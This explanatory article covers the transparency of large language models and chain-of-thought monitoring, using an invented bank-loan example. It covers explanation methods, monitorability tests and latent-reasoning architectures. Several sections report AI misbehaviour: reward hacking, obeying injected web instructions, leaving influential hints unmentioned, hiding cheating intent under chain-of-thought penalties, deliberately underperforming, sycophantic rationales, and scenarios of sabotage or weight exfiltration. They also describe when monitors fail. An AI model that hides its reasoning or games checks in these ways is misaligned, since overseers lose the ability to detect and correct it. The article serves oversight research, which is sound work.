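# Transparency and explainability of large language models, and what happens to them when reasoning is no longer legible

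## What transparency means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. These models now write software, answer customers and help make decisions about people, but their outputs come from arithmetic on billions of numbers that nobody can follow by inspection. Transparency is a broad term for whatever helps people understand the models despite this. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, take it to mean that the people concerned can form an appropriate understanding of what a model can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control its outputs. They add that the field has no agreed definition, and in practice people use the word for at least four different things.

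Recent models write out reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and this text is much of what outsiders can see of how a model reaches an output. Some newer designs do more of that reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read. How much this matters depends on which kind of transparency someone wants and for what purpose.

### How a model produces text

Before a model can process a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, then transforms each list separately. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations, and they differ for every input. The parameters, or weights,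 are the numbers that govern the computation. They are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next.

A forward pass is one trip through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, given the text so far, written p(next token | all earlier tokens). After "the applicant's monthly income is", for instance, most of the probability might fall on currency signs and digits. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs another pass. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, points out that the software picks at random among the likely tokens. The same input can therefore produce different outputs.

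A reasoning model runs the same loop for longer. Developers train it to write a chain of thought (CoT), which is text that the model writes for itself while it works on a task. The text serves as working memory because every token goes back in as input, so a number from the first paragraph is still available in the fifth.

A transformer needs this memory for long problems because each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed number of steps that can build on one another. Later passes can look up the activations of earlier tokens, but only from lower layers, so this does not allow more consecutive steps. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide has to put intermediate results into tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this limit as the length of the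 longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Long reasoning therefore leaves a trace in the text, but the trace may be incomplete or inaccurate, since every pass also does work that never appears as a token.

### A bank and a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess applications for personal loans. The bank pays a developer for access to the model and adds written instructions that set out its lending policy. Under EU law, the developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. For each application, the model receives the form (income, existing debts, loan amount and term), three months of bank statements and a letter from the applicant explaining what the money is for. It can also request a credit report through a software tool. It writes a few hundred words of reasoning, recommends approval or refusal, and drafts a letter giving a reason.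 One applicant receives a refusal that cites her debts and wants to know whether they were the real reason.

The bank and its applicant are invented. Later sections use the same example. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that financial institutions were still cautious about using AI for critical business, especially where customers were involved, but expected such use to spread. There is already enough research on LLMs for credit risk to support a systematic review, *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025).

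### Four kinds of transparency

Documents describe a model as a whole. The best-known template is the model card, which covers a model's inputs and outputs, training data, intended uses and test results, with separate results for different groups of people. Developers of the most capable models publish longer documents, called system cards, that report tests and risks. A bank choosing a model wants this kind of document, as do regulators and auditors who must judge the model before it has made any decisions. The model card template fits general-purpose models badly because nobody can list everything people will do with a language model, whereas a card for a credit scorer can state its inputs and outputs exactly. Liao and Vaughan observe that developers often fall back on sample prompts and responses, which can mislead when they are hand-picked. Even a flawless card would not explain an individual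 decision, such as why the applicant was refused.

She wants an explanation of one decision. The terms for this are used inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model recommended accepting an application, and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced that recommendation. They note that the US standards institute NIST uses the words the other way round. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), and seven treated the two terms as interchangeable. The distinction is worth keeping as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues draw it, because a person can get a true and useful reason for a decision without seeing the model's inner workings.

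The applicant needs a reason that she can understand and then act on or contest, while the bank's supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason is the one that actually drove the decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of machine-written credit explanations, draws this contrast and warns that a fluent reason with no basis in the computation is more persuasive than the correct one. Such a reason could also mislead bank staff. Liao and Vaughan cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system's output when it was wrong. A convincing refusal letter is therefore not evidence that the application was refused for the reason given.

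Insight into a model's internal computation means an account of how its weights and activations produce a behaviour. Developers want this insight so they can find faults that ordinary tests miss. An auditor might want it to check whether a model infers an applicant's ethnicity from her address, even if the model never mentions ethnicity. The auditor would want an experiment showing that the model's recommendation shifts as predicted when someone alters the activations thought to carry the inference, since a diagram of the suspected mechanism would not be enough.

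Monitoring means checking what a model does while it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The monitor is now often a second language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its CoT or both, and that can block an action before it does harm. At the bank, a monitor might stop the model from requesting a credit report on the applicant's husband, or flag reasoning that counts her neighbourhood against her.

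Developers also need transparency. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as central to the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to run. The relevant evidence is how much of the misbehaviour planted or provoked by testers a monitor detects, and how many false alarms it raises.

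| Kind of transparency | Who mainly asks for it | Evidence that would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the model | Deployers, regulators, auditors | Test results, overall and by group; training data; known limits |
| Explanation of one decision | Affected people, deployers, regulators | For the applicant, a reason she can act on or contest; for the regulator, proof that this reason made the difference |
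| Insight into internal computation | Developers, auditors | A mechanism that correctly predicts what happens when somebody alters it |
| Ability to monitor the model at work | Developers, deployers, regulators | Catch rates and false alarms in realistic tests |

Achieving one of these kinds of transparency does not achieve the others. The bank could block every improper credit check and still not know why the model rejected the applicant. She could learn that a slightly higher income would have changed the result, even if nobody, including the developer, understood what the model's layers were doing. A written chain of thought is attractive partly because it seems to offer several kinds of transparency at once. It reads like an explanation, gives a monitor something to search, and exposes some of the computation.

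### From small classifiers to language models

The demand for explanations is older than language models. Lenders could once meet it with models simple enough to read. In a linear score, every input has a visible weight, and in a decision tree, a clerk can follow the branches that led to a refusal. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, large ensembles of trees then predicted default better, by a margin that lenders did not want to give up. Researchers responded with post hoc methods, which do not change the model but study how its output varies with its inputs.

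Two of these methods became standard. LIME, from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that holds only for similar applicants. SHAP, from 2017, starts from a reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, in random order, recording how much each swap changes the prediction. A feature's share of the result is the average change from swapping in its value, taken over several orders and reference applicants.

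European data protection law gave the research some urgency. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. Within months, Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that it would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that one could tell which features mattered most or whether belonging to a minority changed the odds of getting a loan. They thought neural networks might be the hardest to explain.

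Goodman and Flaxman also simulated a lender. Every applicant had the same 95 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender approved a loan only if the lower end of its confidence interval for that chance was above 90 per cent. In samples of 500 people, the lender refused all non-white applicants whenever they made up less than 30 per cent of the population, because it had less data on them. An applicant could hardly have discovered this from her own refusal, but results by group, which belong in a model card, would have shown it at once.

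Other scholars disputed the legal claim. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) denied that the GDPR contained a legally binding right to explanation. It proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision, which requires no account of the model's internal logic. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that she would have got it with £45,000. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) traced the doubt to the GDPR's drafting, which mentions an explanation in the preamble but not in the operative article. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt such a right would be effective, but says the attention to the GDPR helped lawyers and people in other disciplines discuss explanation together.

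Language models disrupt the technical side of this arrangement. SHAP and LIME suit a model with a few dozen named inputs and a single number as output, but the bank's model takes in pages of free text and produces paragraphs in which each token is partly random. The bank can also access the model only through the developer's interface, so it can't use any method that needs the weights.

SHAP can still be applied to a language model, but it takes many runs. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) applies it to three small open models that estimate the chance of repayment from 21 fields of a loan record. Each explanation took 440 runs of the model (4 random orders of the fields × 22 steps per order × 5 reference applicants), and the paper does this for a sample of 250 loans. By the same formula, a 2,000-word file with each word as a separate input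 would need about 40,000 runs, and a reasoning model would generate new reasoning in each one.

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in 2023 and 2024. Eleven found their explanation methods insufficient for their goals, and the reported challenges included models too large for the usual techniques. The sample is small, but the amount of computation SHAP requires also suggests that these techniques are hard to apply to large models.

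Unlike a decision tree, a language model will also produce an explanation on request, which takes one more run. AlMarri and colleagues tested such explanations by asking the three models whether each field helped or hurt an application. All three answered that a high ratio of debt to income hurt it, but SHAP indicated that high ratios raised one model's (Gemma-2-9B's) estimate of the chance of repayment. If such a model wrote a refusal letter that gave the applicant's debts as the reason, the letter would be wrong, and neither the applicant nor the bank could tell by reading it.

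The finding has limits. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the question was about the field in general, not a particular applicant. SHAP is also fallible; Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the known weaknesses of such techniques. The mismatch is a reason to check a model's stated reasons against its behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the two diverge in the much stronger models of 2026.

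Reasoning models brought a different sort of evidence. They write a chain of thought before answering, so it can influence the answer, which a rationale written afterwards cannot. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, called this a unique opportunity for safety, since overseers can search the text for an intent to misbehave. The paper also warned that the opportunity may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

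## Reading the reasoning a model writes down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal something about how a model reaches its output. On hard tasks, a model cannot succeed without writing out its reasoning, and on easier tasks it tends to write it out anyway.

### Why the text carries information

A transformer has to write down parts of a long chain of reasoning because it has limited opaque serial depth, which is the number of consecutive steps it can take without writing anything down. Suppose the bank's model has to total three months of income, subtract the regular payments, compare the remainder with the loan instalment, and apply a policy rule that depends on the result. If this takes more consecutive steps than its layers allow, the model has to write some of the intermediate figures as tokens.

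When a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text must contain information the model uses, but people may not be able to understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. They call the combination of necessity and readability the "externalized reasoning property".

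Models also write down things they don't need to. A model about to exploit a flaw in a test often states the plan first ("Let's hack"). A model that obeys a malicious instruction planted on a web page may write that it is transferring money because the website told it to. This happens partly because developers reward reasoning models for the final answer and mostly don't score the chain of thought, so a sentence about cheating that would lower the reward in the answer usually has no effect on it in the chain of thought. Older models wrote out their steps only when a user asked, and training pushed them to look helpful and harmless in those steps as much as in the rest of their output.

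Habit is the weaker of the two grounds because training can change it. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of monitoring's success so far came from habit and how much from necessity. They also left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They thought it likely for harms that involve planning and avoiding detection, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying its own weights to an outside computer. Other harms, such as refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, involve no planning.

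Monitoring can also fail on tasks where the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, as experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found. The monitor had to judge whether a given attribute was among the key factors behind the answer. A model may need the text for one part of a task and not for another. The bank's model might need it for the affordability calculation but process the applicant's address within a single forward pass. Its reasoning would then contain correct arithmetic and no mention of the address, even if the address had changed the decision.

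### How a monitor reads a chain of thought

The monitor, usually another language model, receives a transcript and a question, such as whether the model relied on anything about where the applicant lives. It returns a judgement, and other software then blocks the action, runs the model again or sends the case to a person. In the system OpenAI runs on its own agents, a highest-priority alert pages the security team.

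Testers vary what the monitor can see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three versions of a monitor. One reads the inputs and the chain of thought. Another reads the inputs, tool calls and final outputs, but not the reasoning. The third, which OpenAI uses in production, reads everything.

Written reasoning matters most when the action is ambiguous. A monitor can see the damage when an agent deletes a database but, as OpenAI points out, a poor result on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't show whether the model failed on purpose. A loan refusal is ambiguous in the same way, because it looks the same whether the model based it on the applicant's debts or her neighbourhood. If the model wrote "this area has a lot of defaults, be cautious", a monitor could flag the sentence and a loan officer could take over. Without such a sentence, a monitor that reads only this one file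 has no evidence of whether the neighbourhood affected the decision.

How accurate the monitor must be depends on how much it costs to respond to an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if running the model again is cheap. Having a loan officer reread every flagged file would cost the bank much more.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported the results of a study called "Monitoring Monitorability". To measure how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, the researchers built 13 evaluations of three designs, with 24 test environments in total.

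An intervention test changes one thing in the model's situation to see whether the monitor can find the effect of that change in the chain of thought. At the bank, testers could run the same application with and without a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. If the note makes refusals more common, the written reasoning should show its influence.

Process tests use tasks that have only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions in advance, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.

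In an outcome-property test, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and tries to predict a property of the output that testers can check independently. In a coding task, the property might be whether the program solves the problem or only tricks the grader. A bank could run the same kind of test on refusal letters by checking whether each letter misstates the applicant's debts, then seeing whether a monitor could predict this from the reasoning.

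*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a complication in the intervention design. An outcome counts as caused by the intervention if it occurs with the intervention and would not have occurred without it, but nobody can observe the same run both ways. Suppose the bank's model refuses the loan in 30 of 100 runs without the manager's note and in 70 of 100 with it. The note caused at least 40 of the 70 refusals. It could have caused all 70, if it also turned the 30 runs that would otherwise have ended in refusal into approvals. The testers therefore know that the note matters, but they can't be certain which refusals a perfect monitor should flag. The problem is worst when the effect is small, so researchers discard weak cases. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks monitorability during the training of open models, leaves out cases where the intervention meaningfully changed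 behaviour in under 5 per cent of instances.

### The g-mean² score

OpenAI's headline measure combines the monitor's catch rate with its ability to leave innocent cases alone:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The metric is called g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. Suppose the testers' best estimate is that the manager's note influenced the model in 40 of 100 loan runs and made no difference in the other 60. A monitor that flags 30 of the 40 has a true positive rate of 0.75. If it also clears 54 of the 60, its true negative rate is 0.9, and its g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

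Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by guessing or by giving every run the same answer. A monitor that flags nothing would be right in 60 of the 100 runs, but its true positive rate is zero, so its g-mean² is also zero. A monitor that flags everything also scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores about 0.25.

The score does not depend on how common the misbehaviour is, so it is useful for comparing models but poor for predicting workload. Suppose the note influences the model in only 1 of 1,000 runs. The same monitor, still scoring 0.675, would raise about 100 false alarms and have a one-in-four chance of missing the one real case.

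### Longer reasoning, larger models and more training

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. However, monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

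Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. One likely explanation is that a longer text gives a model more chances to mention what influenced it. The pattern held again when OpenAI ran the same suite on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although that model's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's at most lengths.

Developers can also choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trained models whose pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, used amounts of computing power that varied by a factor of about 100. A large model can do more of its thinking within each forward pass. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the larger model's ability and was easier to monitor. However, it used more computing power per answer and was sometimes slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls the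 "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and at least one fell noticeably off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, was a particular worry because it might teach a model to skip steps to save tokens. The model's language might also drift away from ordinary English, since nothing rewards it for staying readable. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier training runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI did not rule out that much larger runs would reduce monitorability.

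After the model had answered, the researchers also asked it a follow-up question, such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?", and gave the monitor the new chain of thought as well. This improved detection, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question and not the reasoning behind it. A loan officer at the bank who asked the model whether the neighbourhood had counted would therefore learn less from the reply alone than from the reply and the reasoning leading up to it.

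### Hints that go unmentioned

Experiments on faithfulness are less reassuring. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a judge checks whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A Claude Sonnet model, used as the judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found rates as low as 25 per cent.

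These percentages depend heavily on how the responses are judged. A second method, an automated two-stage pipeline, gave an average of 82.6 per cent for the same 12 models and reversed the order of two OLMo models. The Sonnet judge found acknowledgements in 81.0 per cent of cases for the larger model and 56.9 per cent for the smaller, while the pipeline found them in 71.9 and 80.2 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that models often leave out an influence on their answer, but the exact rate and small differences between models deserve little weight.

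A user who sees only the final answer learns less about what influenced it than one who also sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer in cases where a model followed a misleading hint. When only one of them mentioned the hint, it was almost always the reasoning. Models were more open about following a user's opinion than about following a hint that involved improperly obtained information.

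This can be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that most models are fairly monitorable, partly because following a hint takes almost no reasoning. The model can pick up the suggested answer in a forward pass, and whether it then mentions the hint is a matter of habit. Korbak and colleagues similarly criticized faithfulness tests for mostly using simple questions and not separating reasoning that models write down out of habit from reasoning they need to write down. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could plan a long cyberattack without writing anything down.

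It is more relevant to the bank, because a postcode or a manager's note can give the model a shortcut to a loan recommendation, much as a hint gives it a shortcut to a quiz answer. If the bank's model behaved like the average model in *Lie to Me*, a monitor that relied on explicit mentions of the shortcut would miss about 3 in 10 of the cases where the shortcut had changed the outcome. Newer models can also leave out what influenced them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's stated opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers to health questions while the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale".

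### When training rewards clean reasoning

OpenAI studied what happens when developers penalise a model for writing thoughts such as "Let's hack" in its chain of thought. It did this while training a frontier model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, its early reasoning models. Another language model could effectively flag cheating by reading the chains of thought. But when developers put strong pressure directly on the chain of thought, a model can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

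This happens because the model is still rewarded when its cheating passes the test, and is penalized only for writing that it is cheating. It can avoid the penalty and keep the reward by leaving that out, so training can produce a model that still cheats but gives the developer no sign of it in its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues list several ways that training can also put indirect pressure on the written reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and penalize it. A length penalty may lead the model to leave out steps that a monitor needs. Even if a developer uses a monitor only to find and fix exploitable tests, doing so over several training runs may select for models whose cheating the monitor misses.

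Korbak and colleagues say that rewarding sound reasoning steps in the chain of thought might make models safer, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. However, a monitor may not be able to distinguish a model that has stopped planning to cheat from one that has stopped writing the plan down.

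### Can a model control its own reasoning text?

A model might also hide its reasoning without any training to do so, because it has learned that someone is reading. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could do this. The test suite, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid words that matter to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

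All 13 models did badly, with the frontier models scoring between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. They had usually interpreted the instruction correctly, since many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then continued to do so. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised scores slightly. Prompts optimised for compliance by an automated search raised scores on familiar instructions but worked poorly on new ones.

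Larger models had somewhat more control. Control was lower with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, and one small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten over its training. Longer reasoning may lower control partly because each added sentence is another chance to slip. A model with a 1 per cent chance of slipping in each sentence would get through 10 sentences without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, but through 100 sentences only about 37 per cent.

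OpenAI found the results reassuring, reasoning that a model that can't keep to lowercase while solving a physics problem would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its written reasoning. This is an inference, since the tests measure whether a model follows a user's harmless instruction, and a model with goals of its own might behave differently. OpenAI presents CoT-Control as an early warning and says a low score alone does not guarantee high monitorability.

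*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) complicates this warning. It compares how 12 models rank on control with how they rank on monitorability, and finds that the relationship depends on the type of instruction (adding text, changing its style or suppressing content) and on the monitorability test. A single controllability score is therefore a rough guide at best. The low scores also did not last, as GPT-6 Astra had far more control over its chain of thought six months later.

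### Who gets to read it

All of these methods require someone who can read the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its raw chain of thought. For many commercial models, only the developer can see it, and customers get a summary or nothing.

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it said it hid the model's chain of thought because it did not want to show users text that it had not trained to follow its policies. It also cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, read "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. As a developer who builds on language models, he objected to being unable to see what the model was doing with his prompts.

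The monitoring reason for hiding the text follows from the danger of rewarding clean reasoning. Raw reasoning can contain offensive, mistaken or legally awkward passages, and a company that shows it to millions of people has a strong motive to train those passages away. Korbak and colleagues saw the same risk, but they also saw a benefit in letting users spot and report problems, and made no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning.

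This is a fair argument against publishing raw reasoning to everyone, but a much weaker one against showing it in confidence to an auditor or a safety institute, which would have no interest in making it look presentable. In practice, that access varies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and could see the chain of thought on two of those days. It had no access to the chain of thought of the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when it measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test.

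Summaries are a poor replacement for the full reasoning if they are often missing. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings on Astra appear in OpenAI's system card, reported that the interface available to users did not supply reasoning summaries consistently. Up to 80 per cent were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had intended to monitor summarised reasoning during its cyber evaluations, and it warned that gaps this large could undermine such monitoring if they persisted after release.

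Like any other customer, the bank can check only whatever summary it receives of the reasoning behind the refusal, while the model's developer can run a monitor over the raw reasoning. The applicant has only her letter. If the summary doesn't mention her neighbourhood, the bank cannot tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summary left it out.

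## Architectures that move reasoning out of the text

An ordinary transformer writes out long calculations because it has no other way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one. Researchers have built several designs that add another way, so part of the reasoning stays in the activations and never appears as text. This is called latent reasoning, or "neuralese" when it replaces most of what the model would have written.

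The motive for moving reasoning out of the text is performance. A token carries little information. If a model's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, choosing one conveys at most 16 bits, while the activations behind that choice may be a list of more than 5,000 numbers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a standard model discards this list once it has picked a token. It must then generate more tokens to describe its intermediate results, or compute them again.

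### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, an early large example with 3.5 billion parameters.

Huginn's first two layers turn the input tokens into activations. A block of four layers combines these with a second set of numbers, the state, which starts random. The block produces a new state, then runs again on that state and the same input activations. After the chosen number of loops, two final layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers deep, although the model has only eight layers of weights. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at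 random during training, so a user can choose the number when running the model. The model can also stop looping early, once another loop barely changes its prediction.

A looped model still writes ordinary tokens and can write a chain of thought, but it does more computation per token, so it can leave out some intermediate steps. For a loan application, an ordinary model might write down the applicant's total income, her regular payments, and what remains, while a looped model might write only what remains.

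To see what the loops contributed, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin that went through the middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 9.0 per cent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, five times the twin's 1.8 per cent. On science questions that mostly require recall, it got only about a tenth more right than the twin (80.6 against 73.2 per cent). The looped model also used far more computing power per token, so these results do not show that looping is efficient.

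Other experiments control for that. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), discusses one that compared a 12-layer block run twice with 24 separate layers. Both models did 24 layers of work per token and trained on the same amount of text. With half as many layers of weights, the looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems against the other's 29.3, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. Looping seems to help with reasoning more than with recalling facts, which makes sense if knowledge is stored mostly in the weights.

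At Meta, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an unlooped one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests, for the same amount of training computation. It needed more computation to run. They also fitted a formula for how many parameters the loops are worth. For a model without separate sub-networks it is:

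effective parameters = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

N is the actual number of parameters, N_loop is the number in the repeated block, and R is the number of times the block runs. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted to the data. With one pass, the second term is zero. Each further pass adds less than the one before, and the total gain cannot exceed κ₁ × N_loop. The formula predicted results at 16 passes better than formulas in which the gain grows without limit.

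Developers can add loops to existing models too. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) does this with Qwen3, a family of open models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, three loops gave the best trade-off while doubling the computation, and the gains levelled off beyond five. Looping need not increase the total computation used in training. *UpLoop* (2026) starts with a shallower model and uses the computation this saves to add loops at the end. Its models beat ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, training tokens and total training computation.

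*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that the loops must happen one after another when the model runs, so each one adds to the waiting time. Each also adds to the cache, the store of activations from earlier tokens that a transformer keeps to use when processing later ones. The extra time and memory, along with the diminishing returns, favour a small number of loops, which limits how much reasoning can leave the text.

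Huginn still benefited from written reasoning. When *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed its chain of thought on GSM8K problems, leaving it to rely on its loops, the model scored much lower than when it could write out its steps.

### Thoughts without words

Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, removes stretches of text. A Coconut model feeds its top-layer activations back in as its next input instead of using them to pick a token. Each vector fed back this way is called a "continuous thought". After a set number of them, the model returns to text and writes its answer. If the bank's model worked this way, it could go from the applicant's file to a recommendation with nothing written in between.

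Training begins with written reasoning and replaces it with continuous thoughts one segment at a time. A related method, CODI, trains a model to match its own written reasoning in compressed form.

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. The model solved 41.9 per cent of arithmetic problems with written reasoning, 41.8 per cent with CODI and 35.7 per cent with Coconut. On a task that requires following links through a network of facts, it scored 98 per cent with Coconut and 79 per cent with written reasoning.

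The second result probably reflects the training schedule rather than an advantage of latent reasoning. A control model that went through the same training stages, with fixed filler tokens in place of Coconut's thoughts, scored 95.4 per cent. Coconut still scored 97.8 per cent with its thoughts removed altogether. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts cut Coconut's score from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, so the model did rely on them there, but even with them it did worse than the model that wrote out its steps. At this scale, the best argument for continuous thought is that it might match written reasoning in fewer steps.

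A model that reasons in continuous thoughts is also awkward to train. Developers can train an ordinary transformer on every position in a document at once, because they already know which token comes next. A continuous thought doesn't exist until the model has finished the previous one, so they have to be computed in order during training.

Wang and colleagues found a way around much of this. Their full-bandwidth transformer picks a token, combines it with the top-layer activations that produced it, and feeds both back in. For about the first three-quarters of training, it is trained like a standard transformer. After that, some batches of text go through the network two or three times, and each pass after the first receives the previous pass's activations, shifted by one position. This approximates the feedback while still processing all positions at once. Models with 1 billion parameters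 matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and used less than 1 per cent more computation per token. Their written reasoning was also often shorter. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends this method by feeding back results from several layers instead of only the top one.

The full-bandwidth design poses a less obvious problem for a monitor than Coconut does, because the model still writes a normal chain of thought. A second channel runs alongside the text, and a calculation can continue there from token to token whatever the words are about. Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no depth in the long run. This is true of total depth, since an ordinary model can also build a calculation across thousands of tokens, but an ordinary model has to pass every intermediate result through the text.

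### Revising many tokens at once

Diffusion language models predict many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens. In each step, the model reads the prompt and the whole canvas and predicts a token for every position. It keeps the predictions made with high confidence and replaces the rest with random tokens. It also passes to the next step a vector for each position that blends the likely tokens there. The process can take up to 48 steps but usually stops after 12 to 16. For longer texts, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

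The potential gain is speed. An ordinary model needs 256 sequential passes to write 256 tokens, while DiffusionGemma needs about 12 to 16. Each of its passes does more work, but chips handle parallel work much better than sequential work.

DiffusionGemma can write a chain of thought, and the finished text looks much like any other model's, but the reader can't see the drafts or the order in which the model settled each part. In an ordinary model, a recommendation cannot influence the reasoning written before it, whereas on DiffusionGemma's canvas the two can influence each other. The bank's model could settle on "refuse" at the bottom of the canvas and then fill in reasons above it, and the loan officer would see reasons followed by a conclusion.

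In some diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, only tokens pass from one step to the next, so someone who saved the drafts would have everything that moves between steps. DiffusionGemma's vectors are not directly readable, although Engels and colleagues had some success translating them into tokens.

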